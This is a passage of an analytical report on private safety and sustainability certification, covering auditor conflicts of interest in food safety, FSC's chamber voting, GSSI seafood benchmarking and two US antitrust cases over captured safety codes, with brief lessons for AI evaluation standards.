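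Between the two audits, the farm changed its equipment, partly because the head of its auditor, Bio Food Safety, had suggested replacing a cooling machine that recirculated its water. The owners bought second-hand equipment that had processed potatoes and was hard to clean, and they stopped adding chlorine to the wash water. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered both the equipment and the lack of chlorine probable causes of the contamination. The 2011 auditor noted the missing disinfectant but still gave the higher score.

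The score could be so high because the audit measured little. The president of Primus Labs told the committee that his firm checked whether clients met "current baseline industry standards" and did not push them towards best practice. Doing so, he said, would make the firm "a rogue element". The FDA had issued draft guidance on melons in 2009 but had no specific regulations on processing cantaloupe, and Bio Food Safety did not deduct points when producers ignored guidance.

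GFSI had probably not recognized the schemes behind these two cases, which critics often use against private food certification as a whole. Marler's *Kellogg’s Audits gave Peanut Corporation of America “an overall superior rating”* reproduces a press report in which a Kellogg spokeswoman said the AIB audits of the peanut plant assessed compliance with federally mandated manufacturing practices. A recognized scheme must also require a food-safety management system and a hazard analysis, in which the plant identifies the steps where food could become unsafe and controls each of them. Supermarket News reported that AIB was licensed to audit under SQF, but nothing in Kellogg's description suggests that AIB was using SQF at Blakely.

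For Jensen Farms the evidence is also indirect. The Primus name doesn't show whether the audit was GFSI-recognized, because the PrimusGFS scheme has that recognition. But the audit's narrow content suggests a basic industry check, and so does the advice on equipment, because GFSI does not let an auditing company also act as a consultant.

A later outbreak involved a plant with recognized certification. In 2019, Salmonella in ground beef infected thirteen people in the United States. Nine went to hospital and one died. Investigators traced some of the beef to Central Valley Meat in California. Wang found that the company had held grades of A or AA since September 2013.

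| Case | Rating before the outbreak | What the auditor checked | Recognized by GFSI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut Corporation, 2008–2009 | "Superior" | Federally mandated manufacturing practices | Probably not |
| Jensen Farms, 2011 | 96 percent | Baseline industry practice | Probably not |
| Central Valley Meat, 2019 | A or AA | The certification standard, apparently BRC | Yes |

The first two cases therefore show little about GFSI's list, and a defender of GFSI could fairly cite them as reasons to have one. They do show how an audit can fail when the audited company pays for it, as companies also do under GFSI's recognized schemes. The beef case shows that a recognized certificate does not guarantee safe food, as GFSI states on its website, but one outbreak cannot show whether certified plants are safer on average.

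### The customer who pays for the audit

A supplier usually needs a certificate to sell, and wants it as cheaply as possible. It also chooses and pays the auditor. In *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing*, the legal scholars Lytton and McAllister (2014) argue that this gives auditors a financial reason to be less rigorous. Some investigate less thoroughly, and some judge risks in the client's favour. Lytton and McAllister consider this conflict of interest built into any system in which the audited firm pays, and they compare food auditing with securities ratings.

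This can happen even when auditors are honest. Powell and colleagues note that companies often accept the lowest quote, which tends to buy the shortest audit, and an auditor with less time sees less of the plant. A company that gets a poor result may hire a different auditor the next year. Nobody has to report a failed audit to the authorities, and buyers often do not read the reports closely.

Several studies of grades fit this account. *Choosing Certifiers* (Bar and Zheng, 2019) used BRC's records and found, in Wang's summary, that manufacturers tended to choose certifiers that were nearby, familiar or comparatively lenient. Bar and Zheng also found higher grades where certifiers faced more competition, but this is a correlation, and competition may be strongest where the plants are good. Their earlier paper, *Audit Grades in Food Safety Certification* (Zheng and Bar, 2017), supports a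 more favourable reading. It found that grades rose as plants gained experience with audits, which Zheng and Bar took as a sign that certification improves practice. It also found that firms with more resources got higher grades.

Very few audits end in failure. Among more than 2,000 SQF audits that Wang matched to federally inspected plants, three ended without a grade. More than 85 percent of the BRC audits in Wang's data earned an A or better. A buyer learns little from a grade that almost every plant gets. But the high pass rate doesn't prove that the audits are lenient, because plants prepare for months and can postpone an audit until they are ready.

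Weak audits can also undermine public enforcement in countries where certification affects government inspections. Henson reports that Canadian regulators consider private certification when deciding how often to inspect, and that Britain has a formal programme of lighter inspection for certified businesses.

### Whether certified plants are safer

Powell and colleagues knew of no study comparing audit scores with outbreaks, and noted that nobody had yet evaluated GFSI's approach. The closest evidence they could cite was a Tennessee study of more than 160,000 government restaurant inspections over seven years, which found no difference in scores between restaurants with outbreaks and those without.

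In a dissertation written a decade later, Wang combined federal inspectors' records on American meat and poultry plants from July 2012 to December 2017 with SQF and BRC audits. Federal inspectors visit these plants whether or not they are certified. The matched data covered 851 plants with SQF certificates, 462 with BRC certificates and 4,651 with neither. The inspectors' records give two measures of safety that do not depend on the private auditors: the share of sanitary checks a plant passed, and the results of laboratory tests for bacteria such as Salmonella.

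Plants with better audit grades also did better on the sanitary checks, after Wang controlled for plant size, type and location. They did not do significantly better in the laboratory tests, though the laboratory data were sparse, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. But the private auditors did not test products, and Wang concludes that their visits are no replacement for laboratory sampling.

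BRC's grades became more informative when it added a higher one. Until 2015, the top grade was A. BRC then introduced AA, and plants with an AA did significantly better on federal sanitary checks than plants with an A. This is a small example of a private scheme successfully tightening its own pass mark.

To see whether certification changed behaviour, Wang followed plants from a year before their first audit to six months after it. SQF plants improved slowly. They failed about 1.43 percent of sanitary checks before the audit, and five months after it the failure rate was 0.66 percentage points lower. BRC plants showed no improvement. The SQF result is fragile, because only one of the seven monthly estimates was significant at the 5 percent level. Among small plants that process both meat and poultry, the estimates after the audit were no higher than those before it.

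BRC allowed more minor faults at its top grade than SQF did, although GFSI claims that the two schemes' certificates are interchangeable. BRC plants also had lower compliance before their first audit, even when Wang compared plants of the same size or type. Wang suggests that some plants may have chosen BRC because a high grade was easier to get, but leaves the question open. If so, recognizing both schemes let suppliers choose the easier one, a known risk of mutual recognition.

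Wang also tested whether plants cleaned up just before each annual audit and relaxed afterwards. Compliance rose before audits and fell afterwards, but by no more than 0.13 percentage points, and the estimates were too imprecise to prove a pattern. Federal inspectors visit meat plants all year, so these plants are a poor place to look for such behaviour. A peanut plant without regular federal visits would have more freedom to clean up only for the audit.

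Most of this research compares certified plants with one another or with their own past performance. Wang cites a 2019 study by Hu and Zheng that comes closer to comparing certified and uncertified firms, and it found better laboratory results at the certified ones. But companies choose whether to seek certification, and careful companies are more likely to do so, so the difference may have existed before they were audited.

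### The burden on suppliers

Companies that have been through certification tend to speak well of it. In a survey published by Crandall and colleagues in 2017 and cited by Wang, 74 percent of producers of low-risk foods agreed that the GFSI process had helped them comply with regulation, as did 64 percent of producers of high-risk foods, where safety matters most. These are the opinions of companies that had invested in the process, and Wang's inspection data only partly support them.

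The costs fall hardest on small suppliers. GlobalGAP, a farm standard that European retailers started and GFSI recognizes, is the main example. A farmer may need new chemical storage, written records, laboratory tests and a yearly audit, which are mostly fixed costs. Henson's review includes cases in which small farmers lost access to export markets, especially where certification was expensive. Several low- and middle-income countries have complained at the World Trade Organization that private standards, GlobalGAP above all, are unscientific and too burdensome.

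Other studies in the same review found that farmers gained higher or steadier prices, better productivity, and better health from handling chemicals more carefully. Studies of farmers who supply under a standard may miss those who gave up or never tried, so good results among participants do not rule out exclusion. Henson finds the evidence mixed overall, for trade as well as for small farmers. One study he cites found that export performance suffered particularly in low-income countries.

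Rising requirements also pushed out the owners of two of the first four schemes that GFSI recognized. EFSIS, whose owner carried out its own audits, also could not meet a requirement that schemes be open to companies beyond the owner's members or customers. For the Dutch HACCP scheme, meeting every requirement became increasingly difficult and expensive. The organization behind it pursued its international ambitions through FSSC 22000, which has GFSI recognition, and kept Dutch HACCP as a local system for traditional production.

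The two exits point to different effects of a meta-standard. EFSIS left because of a rule that made audits more independent. Dutch HACCP's exit better fits the worry about lost variety, since it suited small traditional producers and left because the cost of staying was too high to justify. The number of recognized schemes still grew from four to twelve, although Henson reports that five or six standards now account for most certified food factories.

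There is little direct evidence on whether buyers' standards blocked or encouraged new safety methods. Henson argues that detailed standards and regular audits spread technical knowledge, especially to weaker companies, but this concerns methods that already exist. Jensen Farms is one anecdote on the other side, because its auditor treated going beyond common practice as out of bounds. The outbreak led many large retailers to begin testing cantaloupe for bacteria, and retail stores to require auditors to take samples from surfaces in the plants they visited. No comparable record shows a GFSI scheme rejecting a company's better method.

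### Safeguards on the auditors

GFSI has relied mainly on layers of supervision above the individual auditor. In 2016 its chair, Mike Robach of the food company Cargill, defended this arrangement in Quality Assurance Magazine as having "several checks and balances built into the system". By 2020 GFSI had concluded that it was not enough to benchmark schemes, and it acknowledged "understandable concern" about the quality of audits and the competence of some auditors.

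The knowledge exam tests competence, so it might have exposed an auditor who did not know that peanuts can carry Salmonella, but a well-informed auditor may still want to keep a client. Surprise visits make it harder for a plant to look better than usual during an audit, but the plant still pays the auditor. Wang's data end in 2017, before the exam began, so they cannot show whether it improved anything.

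Public supervision of the auditors reached only part of the industry. *Congressional Representatives Press FDA For Action on Third-Party Audits* (Carvajal, 2012) reported that members of the House committee asked the FDA for new rules on private audits after the cantaloupe outbreak. A 2011 law had already required the agency to set up accreditation for auditors, and the FDA finalized its rule in 2015. But the programme is voluntary and covers foreign food facilities, according to *The Battle between Public and Private Food Safety Standards* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. It would not have applied to the auditors of Jensen Farms or the Blakely plant.

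The most direct test of a remedy comes from a different industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required certain factories to have a yearly pollution audit, and the factories chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year field experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

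- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The repeat measurements, called back-checks, also showed that 59 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while auditors under the old system had reported only 7 percent. Many of the readings those auditors reported were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations.

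This is stronger evidence than anything in the food literature, because plants were assigned to the new system at random, so careful companies could not select themselves into it. The experiment also measured pollution itself, whereas most food studies measure only grades or inspection results. Its main limitation is that the plants received all the changes together, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from the back-checks.

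GFSI's system still lets a supplier ask several licensed certifiers for quotes and pick one. Scheme owners already license the certifiers, so in principle they could also assign them and collect the fees. Back-checks would be harder than for chimneys, which a technician can measure twice, because a second food auditor arrives on another day, after the plant has cleaned its floors and moved on to another batch. An AI developer that hires its own third-party evaluator creates the same conflict of interest as a Gujarat factory did when it hired its own auditor. The remedy may transfer better to AI than to food, because a second team can rerun an automated evaluation on exactly the same model if the developer gives it access.

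## Forest and seafood standards that gave campaign groups a vote

Only companies vote on GFSI's requirements. Timber and seafood standards began differently because environmental groups wanted them before most companies did. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certifies forests and their wood, and gives environmental groups a third of its votes. The Global Sustainable Seafood Initiative (GSSI) recognizes seafood labels much as GFSI recognizes food-safety schemes, and its board includes both nonprofits and fishing companies. Because these groups had votes, companies could not rewrite the rules alone, but a company could still choose a different label.

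### Three chambers with equal weight

After governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, leading environmental groups turned to certification, as Cashore, Auld and colleagues recount in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (2007). The groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 with social campaigners and some wood companies.

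FSC's members decide its main rules in a General Assembly, which FSC's *Statutes* divide into three chambers. The economic chamber includes forest companies, manufacturers, retailers and certifiers. Trade unions, indigenous organisations and development groups belong to the social chamber, and conservation groups to the environmental one. Each chamber has a third of the voting power, however many members it has. If 400 companies and 100 social organisations belonged, one company's vote would weigh a quarter as much as one social organisation's, and recruiting another 400 companies would halve it again. (The real weights also balance richer and poorer countries, and limit individual members to a tenth of their group's vote.)

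A motion needs a majority in every chamber and two thirds of all votes. Two united chambers therefore cannot overrule the third. Slightly more than half of any one chamber, or about a sixth of the total voting power, can block a motion.

The board works in a similar way. Each chamber has four of the twelve directors. If the directors can't reach consensus, a decision needs seven votes, including at least two from each chamber. Certifiers can vote in the assembly but can't sit on the board.

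### What the chambers blocked in 2022

The October 2022 assembly shows how the rule works. Every company that handles FSC wood between the forest and the shop needs a "chain of custody" certificate. Auditors check each company separately, and according to the head of Preferred by Nature, a nonprofit certifier, they had no system for comparing the volume a seller recorded with the volume its customer recorded. A dishonest trader could buy 100 tonnes of certified wood and sell 150 tonnes as certified. FSC had blocked 88 companies for fraud in the previous year, out of about 50,000 certificates, and its director general said he suspected the number of false claims was significantly higher.

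Some members, including the home-improvement chain Kingfisher, proposed a system to track volumes. Another motion would have required companies that advertise a chain-of-custody certificate to handle some certified wood. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* reports the votes. The social chamber's shares can be calculated from them because the overall result is the average of three equal chambers.

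| Motion | Environmental | Social | Economic | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track volumes between companies | 90% | about 86% | 46% | 74% | Failed |
| Require certificate holders to handle certified wood | 93% | about 88% | 26% | 69% | Failed |

Both motions won more than two thirds of the vote and failed only because most of the economic chamber opposed them. On volume tracking, the opponents in that chamber held 18 percent of the total vote. Earthsight, a campaign group that has long investigated FSC-certified companies, also counts the defeat of a motion on the culture at FSC's headquarters as an industry veto. That motion won only 52 percent overall, so it would have failed even without the economic chamber's veto.

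The same rule protected the campaigners when 73 percent of the economic chamber supported a motion to change the grounds for expelling members. Earthsight believed the motion was aimed at groups that had signed an open letter criticising FSC. The social and environmental chambers rejected it, but that level of support would have been enough to pass it in an organisation where only companies vote, such as GFSI.

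Campaign groups also voted for a change that large companies wanted. FSC had refused to certify plantations that replaced natural forest after 1994, and the pulp and paper industry had lobbied for years to move the date. The assembly moved it to 2020, with 90 percent of the environmental chamber in favour. Supporters hoped companies seeking certification would have to compensate communities harmed by the earlier clearances. The Rainforest Action Network, which campaigned against the change, feared it would let two notorious Indonesian paper companies regain FSC certification. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is a poor example of capture, because groups with the power to stop the change chose to support it.

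Equal chambers make a rule hard to change in either direction, so they favour whoever likes the existing text. FSC (2025) reports that members did return to volume tracking in October 2025, when the assembly passed a motion for "a roadmap" towards a volume control system, three years after rejecting the system itself. A chamber system for AI evaluation would have the same bias. If the first version of a test were too easy, the frontier developers' chamber could keep it that way by voting no.

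FSC's votes have not changed who pays the auditors either. Forest companies pay their certifiers directly, which Lytton and McAllister criticised in food auditing. In 2017 the members passed a motion to examine threats to the system's integrity, and a report that FSC commissioned acknowledged that direct payment was one. Earthsight says that FSC then cited higher costs and "poor uptake" as the main obstacles to reform and left the matter unresolved. Poor uptake means that companies would decline the label, which FSC's members cannot prevent by voting.

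### Leaving for the industry's label

Companies that decline FSC can often get another forest label. European forest owners founded the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) in 1999 as an alternative to FSC. PEFC is a meta-standard that recognizes national schemes if they meet its requirements. In the United States, it recognizes the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which the American Forest & Paper Association founded. A landowner who finds FSC too expensive can choose SFI and still sell certified wood if the customer accepts both.

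This could start a race to the bottom, in which FSC loosens its rules to keep landowners from leaving. Researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about whether it did. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, traced many of the conflicts to different ideas of stringency. They separated three kinds:

- **Scope** is the range of issues that a standard addresses, such as logging near streams.
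- **Prescriptiveness** is how far the standard lays down mandatory requirements on those issues. "Have a policy on streams" is less prescriptive than "leave a strip of trees along every stream".
- **Performance level** is how demanding the requirement is, such as the width of the strip.

They then compared FSC's American standard with SFI's on 48 social and environmental issues between 2008 and 2016. The two standards covered similar ground, and their scope hardly changed, though both began to address carbon emissions in 2010. Both became more prescriptive, but FSC's did so more, which widened the gap in a pattern the researchers call "upwardly divergent". They could compare most performance levels only in words, but the differences were often clear. For example, FSC normally required landowners to map old-growth forest as conservation forest, while SFI asked them to support and take part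 in conservation programmes but did not require them to identify old growth on their own land.

FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, whereas many of SFI's may have benefited them. The researchers suggest that an industry programme helps companies coordinate on shared interests, such as the industry's reputation.

This is good evidence against a race to the bottom, at least in the written rules, because both FSC and its industry-backed rival became stricter while they competed. But a growing gap between their standards gives landowners more reason to choose the easier label. Judge-Lord and colleagues did not measure audits or enforcement, and their results cannot isolate the effect of FSC's chambers, since the two programmes differ in much more than their voting rules.

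This distinction is useful for AI standards. Anyone who compared FSC and SFI by scope alone would have rated them about equal. Two AI evaluation standards could likewise both cover biological weapons, while one requires the developer to have a testing policy and the other sets a score the model must not exceed.

Campaign groups can leave too, and Earthsight reports that many of FSC's founding environmental groups have. The environmental chamber keeps its third of the vote, but the remaining members cast it, and they are likely to be less critical than those who left.

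### A seafood benchmark with a mixed board

Seafood has more labels than timber. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) certifies wild fisheries. *Ecolabeled seafood and sustainable consumption in the Canadian context* describes how Iceland, Japan and Alaska resisted it by setting up their own certification. The conservation group WWF and the Dutch trade organisation IDH founded the Aquaculture Stewardship Council (ASC) for farmed fish in 2010. It competes with Best Aquaculture Practices (BAP), which an industry association had started earlier.

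*Evaluating antimicrobial resistance in the global shrimp industry* describes GSSI as a response to confusion caused by the growing number of labels. GSSI launched its Global Benchmark Tool in October 2015. The tool contains what GSSI (2022) calls essential and supplementary components. A scheme must meet every essential component that applies to it. Supplementary components are voluntary and show what else the scheme does.

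The essential components are based on guidelines from the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a United Nations agency. They require, among other things, independence between the scheme's owner and its certifiers, a complaints procedure, competent auditors and stakeholder involvement. Because the minimum comes from public guidelines, the board controls only part of the threshold. GFSI's committee has no comparable outside text to start from.

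The steps that GSSI's *Benchmark Process* sets out are otherwise much like GFSI's, and the steering board makes the final decision.

The board is where GSSI differs most from GFSI. GSSI's *Annual Report 2025* lists fifteen members:

| Background | Seats | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and a fishing industry association | 7 | American Seafoods, Ahold Delhaize, Sodexo |
| Nonprofit organisations | 4 | FishWise, New England Aquarium, IDH |
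| Public agencies | 2 | FAO, the German development agency GIZ |
| University | 1 | Heriot-Watt |
| Certification scheme | 1 | MarinTrust |

The nonprofits have about a quarter of the seats, and companies do not have a majority. FSC, by contrast, reserves two thirds of its votes for members outside business. WWF and Greenpeace, the best-known campaign groups in the field, have no seat. One of the two co-chairs works for American Seafoods, a fishing company.

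Companies also help pay for GSSI. The seafood supplier Oddisea SuperFrozen, which joined in 2025, describes itself as a funding partner that relies significantly on GSSI's benchmarking. Such companies gain when more of the fish they sell carries an accepted label, so they have a reason to want more schemes recognized. This doesn't show that they influenced any decision.

GSSI has recognized schemes from both sides of the earlier disputes. These include the MSC, the Icelandic and Japanese schemes, and the one that began in Alaska. In aquaculture, it recognized both the ASC and BAP.

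### Strict and lax labels with the same recognition

Critics object that this makes stricter and laxer labels look equal. GSSI (2024) recognized the MSC as "in alignment" with all applicable essential components, and GSSI (2026) used the same words for BAP, so a buyer who only wants to know whether a label is acceptable gets the same answer for both. Readers who want more detail can find differences in the benchmark reports, which also show which supplementary components each scheme meets.

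GSSI encouraged buyers to treat the answer as sufficient. When it launched the tool, its partners committed to supporting all recognized schemes, according to a release reproduced in The Aquaculturists' *GSSI* (2015). Other organisations have since written rules that treat these schemes equally. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Seafood Stewardship Index Final Methodology* (2022), which sets out how the alliance ranks seafood companies, groups GSSI-benchmarked schemes in one class with schemes that follow the code of ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards. MarinTrust, a fishmeal and fish oil certifier whose chief executive sits on GSSI's board, has since August 2025 automatically accepted fisheries certified under any GSSI-benchmarked standard.

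The recognized schemes do differ. As with the forest labels, standards with a similar scope can make different demands. Samerwong and colleagues (2020), in *A capability approach to assess aquaculture sustainability standard compliance*, compared four standards used in Thailand and found that they covered a similar range of issues. BAP had 157 requirements, graded as critical, major or minor. The ASC's shrimp standard had 110 indicators, all measuring farm performance. The counts alone do not show which standard is harder to meet.

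The evidence that the schemes differ is clearer in how they treat local people. SeaChoice, a Canadian coalition of environmental groups, assessed the ASC, BAP and the farm standard GlobalGAP. Perishable News' *Aquaculture Certifications Exclude Local Stakeholders at Their Peril* reports that all three said they followed guidelines on involving stakeholders, such as GSSI's. SeaChoice found that all three could improve, but that the ASC was the most inclusive. The essential component on stakeholders had evidently not led the schemes to include local people equally.

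GSSI defends recognition by arguing that it certifies a minimum, since a recognized scheme meets requirements "set out in internationally agreed codes and guidelines" (GSSI, 2025). On this view, the supplementary components show each scheme's own approach, and a retailer that wants more can ask for it. This is a fair defence of the benchmark's text but a weaker defence of the 2015 commitment, which gave schemes no commercial reward for exceeding the minimum.

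The minimum has also risen in places. *GBT Framework Changes from V1 to V2* (GSSI, 2022) describes how GSSI merged some supplementary components into essential ones when it revised the tool, which made at least part of what had been optional compulsory for every scheme. However, the stated purpose was to reduce the number of components, so the change is only modest evidence that GSSI wanted stricter rules.

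Labels can save farms work without being declared equal. The ASC, BAP and GlobalGAP have agreed on combined checklists for farms that want more than one certificate, so a farm can prepare for several audits together while each label keeps its own pass mark. A proposal in the Global Seafood Alliance's *Defined tiers could provide clearer framework* would divide farm certification into three tiers above the common GSSI baseline. The alliance owns BAP, so this idea came from the industry's side. The equivalent for AI models would be a common minimum standard with published higher grades, so that developers that exceed the minimum get visible credit.

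### How Walmart made an industry label stricter

BAP's history is evidence that an industry's label doesn't have to stay lax. In 1999 BAP's owner, then called the Global Aquaculture Alliance, published a booklet of good practices for shrimp farms. Industry representatives wrote almost all of it. WWF objected that nobody had consulted environmental groups, academics or public regulators. When the alliance later began to certify farms, it set up a certifier that had close financial ties to it, so each approved farm brought the alliance more revenue.

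In *Gatekeeper power*, Van der Ven (2018) traced how this changed, using archived web pages and interviews with ten people who worked for standards organisations. Walmart wanted a label for farmed seafood, and around 2004 it asked the environmental group Conservation International to vet the candidates. BAP was not independent enough, so to gain access to Walmart's suppliers it separated the certifier from the body that wrote the standard. From late 2005 it also overhauled its procedures to involve environmental groups. One employee of the alliance recalled Conservation International's message: "we think you would be a good fit, but you need to reorganize yourself".

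Conservation International had no vote in BAP. Its influence came from Walmart, a buyer that could have chosen another label and was vulnerable to campaigns against its brand. Walmart's option to leave therefore favoured a more demanding standard. Van der Ven presents this as a surprising single case and does not claim that it is typical. By 2017 BAP certified more than two million tonnes of seafood, nearly twice as much as the ASC, so it evidently did not lose its market by becoming more independent.

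The large customers of frontier developers could play the same part if they refused models tested only under a lax standard. They would have good reason to do so over failures that harm their own business, such as a model leaking client data, but less reason to insist on tests for biological weapons, because an attack would harm everyone and not the buyer in particular.

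## Two American safety codes used against a rival product

Timber companies can choose between forest labels, but makers of wiring and boiler equipment in the United States have less choice because most states write the main safety codes for these products into law. In two cases that reached the Supreme Court, established manufacturers had used one of these codes against a competitor. The bodies that wrote the codes had tens of thousands of members, including insurers, academics and public officials, whereas GFSI is a group of dominant firms.

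### The vote on plastic conduit

Electrical conduit is the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. In the 1970s the National Electrical Code permitted steel conduit. Carlon, a division of the company Indian Head, made a flexible version from PVC plastic and considered it cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. To sell it widely, Carlon needed the code to permit it. A 1982 survey found that 26 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) had adopted the code word for word and another 19 with amendments.

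The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body with about 31,500 members, revises the code every three years. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the procedure in *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987). A proposal went first to a panel of experts, where no single interest could hold more than a third of the seats. If the panel approved it, the members could comment, and the panel considered it again. The members at the annual meeting then decided by simple majority.

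Carlon applied in 1978. The panel first rejected the proposal, but approved it in December 1979 after more fact-finding and field demonstrations.

In early 1980, Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to bring as many voters as possible to the annual meeting. Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote. Allied recruited 155 people, including employees, sales agents and the wife of its national sales director, and paid over $100,000 for their membership and attendance. Together the steel companies had 230 votes.

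At the meeting in Boston that May, Allied seated its voters according to a chart, and group leaders with walkie-talkies told them how to vote. Few of the voters had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke against the proposal. A motion to send the proposal back to the panel passed by 394 votes to 390, which kept plastic conduit out of the 1981 code. If all 155 of Allied's recruits voted for the motion, it would have failed without them by 239 to 390.

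Members could overrule the experts when the code was revised, so Allied could gain control by adding members instead of persuading the experts. It did this in front of hundreds of people, and trade magazines complained afterwards. Carlon was badly prepared. The man who ran its campaign believed until about 18 April that the rules did not allow a motion to overrule the experts. By then it was too late to enrol new members, but Carlon did ask for support from plastics companies, fire marshals and others who could already vote.

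Carlon appealed to the NFPA's board, which found that Allied had circumvented the rules without breaking them. Carlon then sued. The jury decided that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. It found that this had cost Carlon $3.8 million in profits, and American antitrust law triples such awards.

### Why following the rules was no defence

US antitrust law allows companies to lobby the government for a law that hurts their competitors. The courts call this protection the Noerr doctrine, after a 1961 case about railways that campaigned against truckers. Allied argued that it had done much the same, since so many governments copy the electrical code. The trial judge agreed and set the verdict aside. Three other district courts had already ruled similarly.

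The appeals court restored the verdict, reasoning that nobody at the NFPA answers to the general public the way legislators answer to voters. Allied could also have lobbied the states and cities directly, since many of them amended the code before adopting it.

The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed this decision by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). It held that a company with an economic interest in a standard has no Noerr immunity if it helps decide the standard's content in a private association of market participants. Following the association's rules did not protect Allied, because an association cannot make anticompetitive conduct lawful by adopting rules with inadequate safeguards.

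The ruling covers only the harm that a standard does "of its own force in the marketplace", for example when buyers avoid a product because the code leaves it out. Carlon claimed damages only for this kind of harm, not for sales it lost because governments had made the code law. Companies that persuade a government to restrict trade remain immune. A small AI developer could therefore find it hard to recover losses caused by a legislature adopting a skewed evaluation standard, and those might be most of its losses.

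Allied's conduct meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The company admitted its commercial interest and its agreement with the other steel makers, which leaves little doubt about action or intent. The panel's approval also provides a baseline for judging the vote, which went against it. But the experts had reversed themselves once, and both sides accepted that safety concerns had an objective basis, since burning PVC can give off toxic smoke.

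Allied's lawyer emphasized this at oral argument, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988) transcript. He pointed out that the NFPA's directors still had doubts about safety when they refused Carlon an interim amendment, and that the 1984 code allowed plastic conduit only in buildings of up to about three storeys. He also quoted the jury's finding that Carlon had had "a full and effective appeal".

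The case is therefore strong evidence that a company can buy the outcome of a vote, but weaker evidence that the public got a worse code. The courts did not have to decide whether the code was worse because, in the Second Circuit's view, scientific support for keeping a product out is no defence to an antitrust charge.

### The letter about a boiler device

The steel companies needed 230 votes. In the other case, four men at a dinner were enough.

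If the water in a heating boiler falls too low, the boiler can overheat and explode. A low-water fuel cut-off stops the fuel before that happens. McDonnell & Miller had led this market for about fifty years with a float device, and made 70 to 85 percent of the sales of that type. Hydrolevel, a small company, entered the market in 1965 with an electrical probe. Boiling water surges and sometimes drops below the probe while the level is still safe, so Hydrolevel added a delay of 60 to 90 seconds before the fuel stopped.

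Both companies had to satisfy the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which 46 states had adopted. The code required a cut-off to stop the fuel automatically "when the surface of the water falls to the lowest visible part" of the boiler's water gauge. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice chairman of the subcommittee that wrote and interpreted this part of the code. The subcommittee's chairman, T.R. Hardin, was an executive at Hartford Steam Boiler, the country's leading boiler insurer.

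In early 1971 the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, which had bought McDonnell & Miller's floats for years, decided to switch to Hydrolevel. The Second Circuit's *Hydrolevel Corp. v. American Soc. of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1981) describes what followed. In March, James and Hardin met McDonnell & Miller's president and head of sales, and they agreed to send ASME a question about time delays. James and Hardin worded the question in a way they believed would produce a negative answer. The head of sales signed the letter, which went out on 12 April and did not mention Hydrolevel or the help James and Hardin had given.

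ASME's secretary for the boiler code forwarded the letter to the chairman of the responsible subcommittee, as the procedure required. The chairman was Hardin, who had helped write the letter. A chairman could outline an "unofficial" reply without consulting the subcommittee if the inquiry could be answered directly from the code. Hardin decided that this one could, and nobody reviewed his decision.

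The reply of 29 April stated that a cut-off must operate "immediately and positively" at the specified level, and that a time delay would give no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous point. The appeals court noticed that this does not follow, because an installer can mount the device higher on the boiler so that, even after a delay, the fuel stops before the water reaches the limit.

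Hardin exercised control through the code's threshold, which he moved by interpretation without changing the text. His reply, on ASME's stationery, made the code appear to forbid Hydrolevel's device, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers to discourage them from buying from Hydrolevel. This is a cheap way to raise a rival's costs, because Hydrolevel had to overcome ASME's apparent judgment in each sale, while McDonnell & Miller did not have to change its own product.

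Hydrolevel learned of the letter in early 1972, when it found that a former customer had a copy. It asked ASME for a correction that March. The full subcommittee, which James chaired by then, confirmed part of Hardin's interpretation. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), Hydrolevel continued to meet resistance from customers and sued after James's part in drafting the inquiry became public.

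A jury put the damage at $3.3 million. The trial judge subtracted $800,000 that other defendants had paid to settle, then tripled the rest, to $7.5 million. The appeals court upheld ASME's liability but ordered a new trial on the amount.

It is hard to say how many sales Hydrolevel lost because of the letter. In the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court argument in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), ASME's lawyer said that Hydrolevel had never had any commercial success, so it might have struggled anyway. But he did not defend the letter, saying that "the loaded letter got a loaded response" and that the salesmen had used it unfairly.

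ASME argued that it had gained nothing. Two volunteers had acted for somebody else's benefit, and the society did not know for a long time. The U.S. Supreme Court still held ASME liable, because Hardin had appeared to speak with ASME's authority and the society's reputation gave the reply influence. The justices also reasoned that if a standards body were liable only when it had approved its officials' conduct, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what they did. The body is also in the best position to prevent the abuse.

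### How common such harm is

Nobody has a reliable count of how often companies misuse safety codes against rivals. ASME alone had more than 400 codes and standards and over 10,000 volunteers on its committees, so two scandals are weak evidence of how standards bodies usually behave. Lawsuits are also a poor measure, because a company can sue only if it discovers what happened and can afford years of litigation. Hydrolevel might never have learned of the letter if a customer had not kept a copy.

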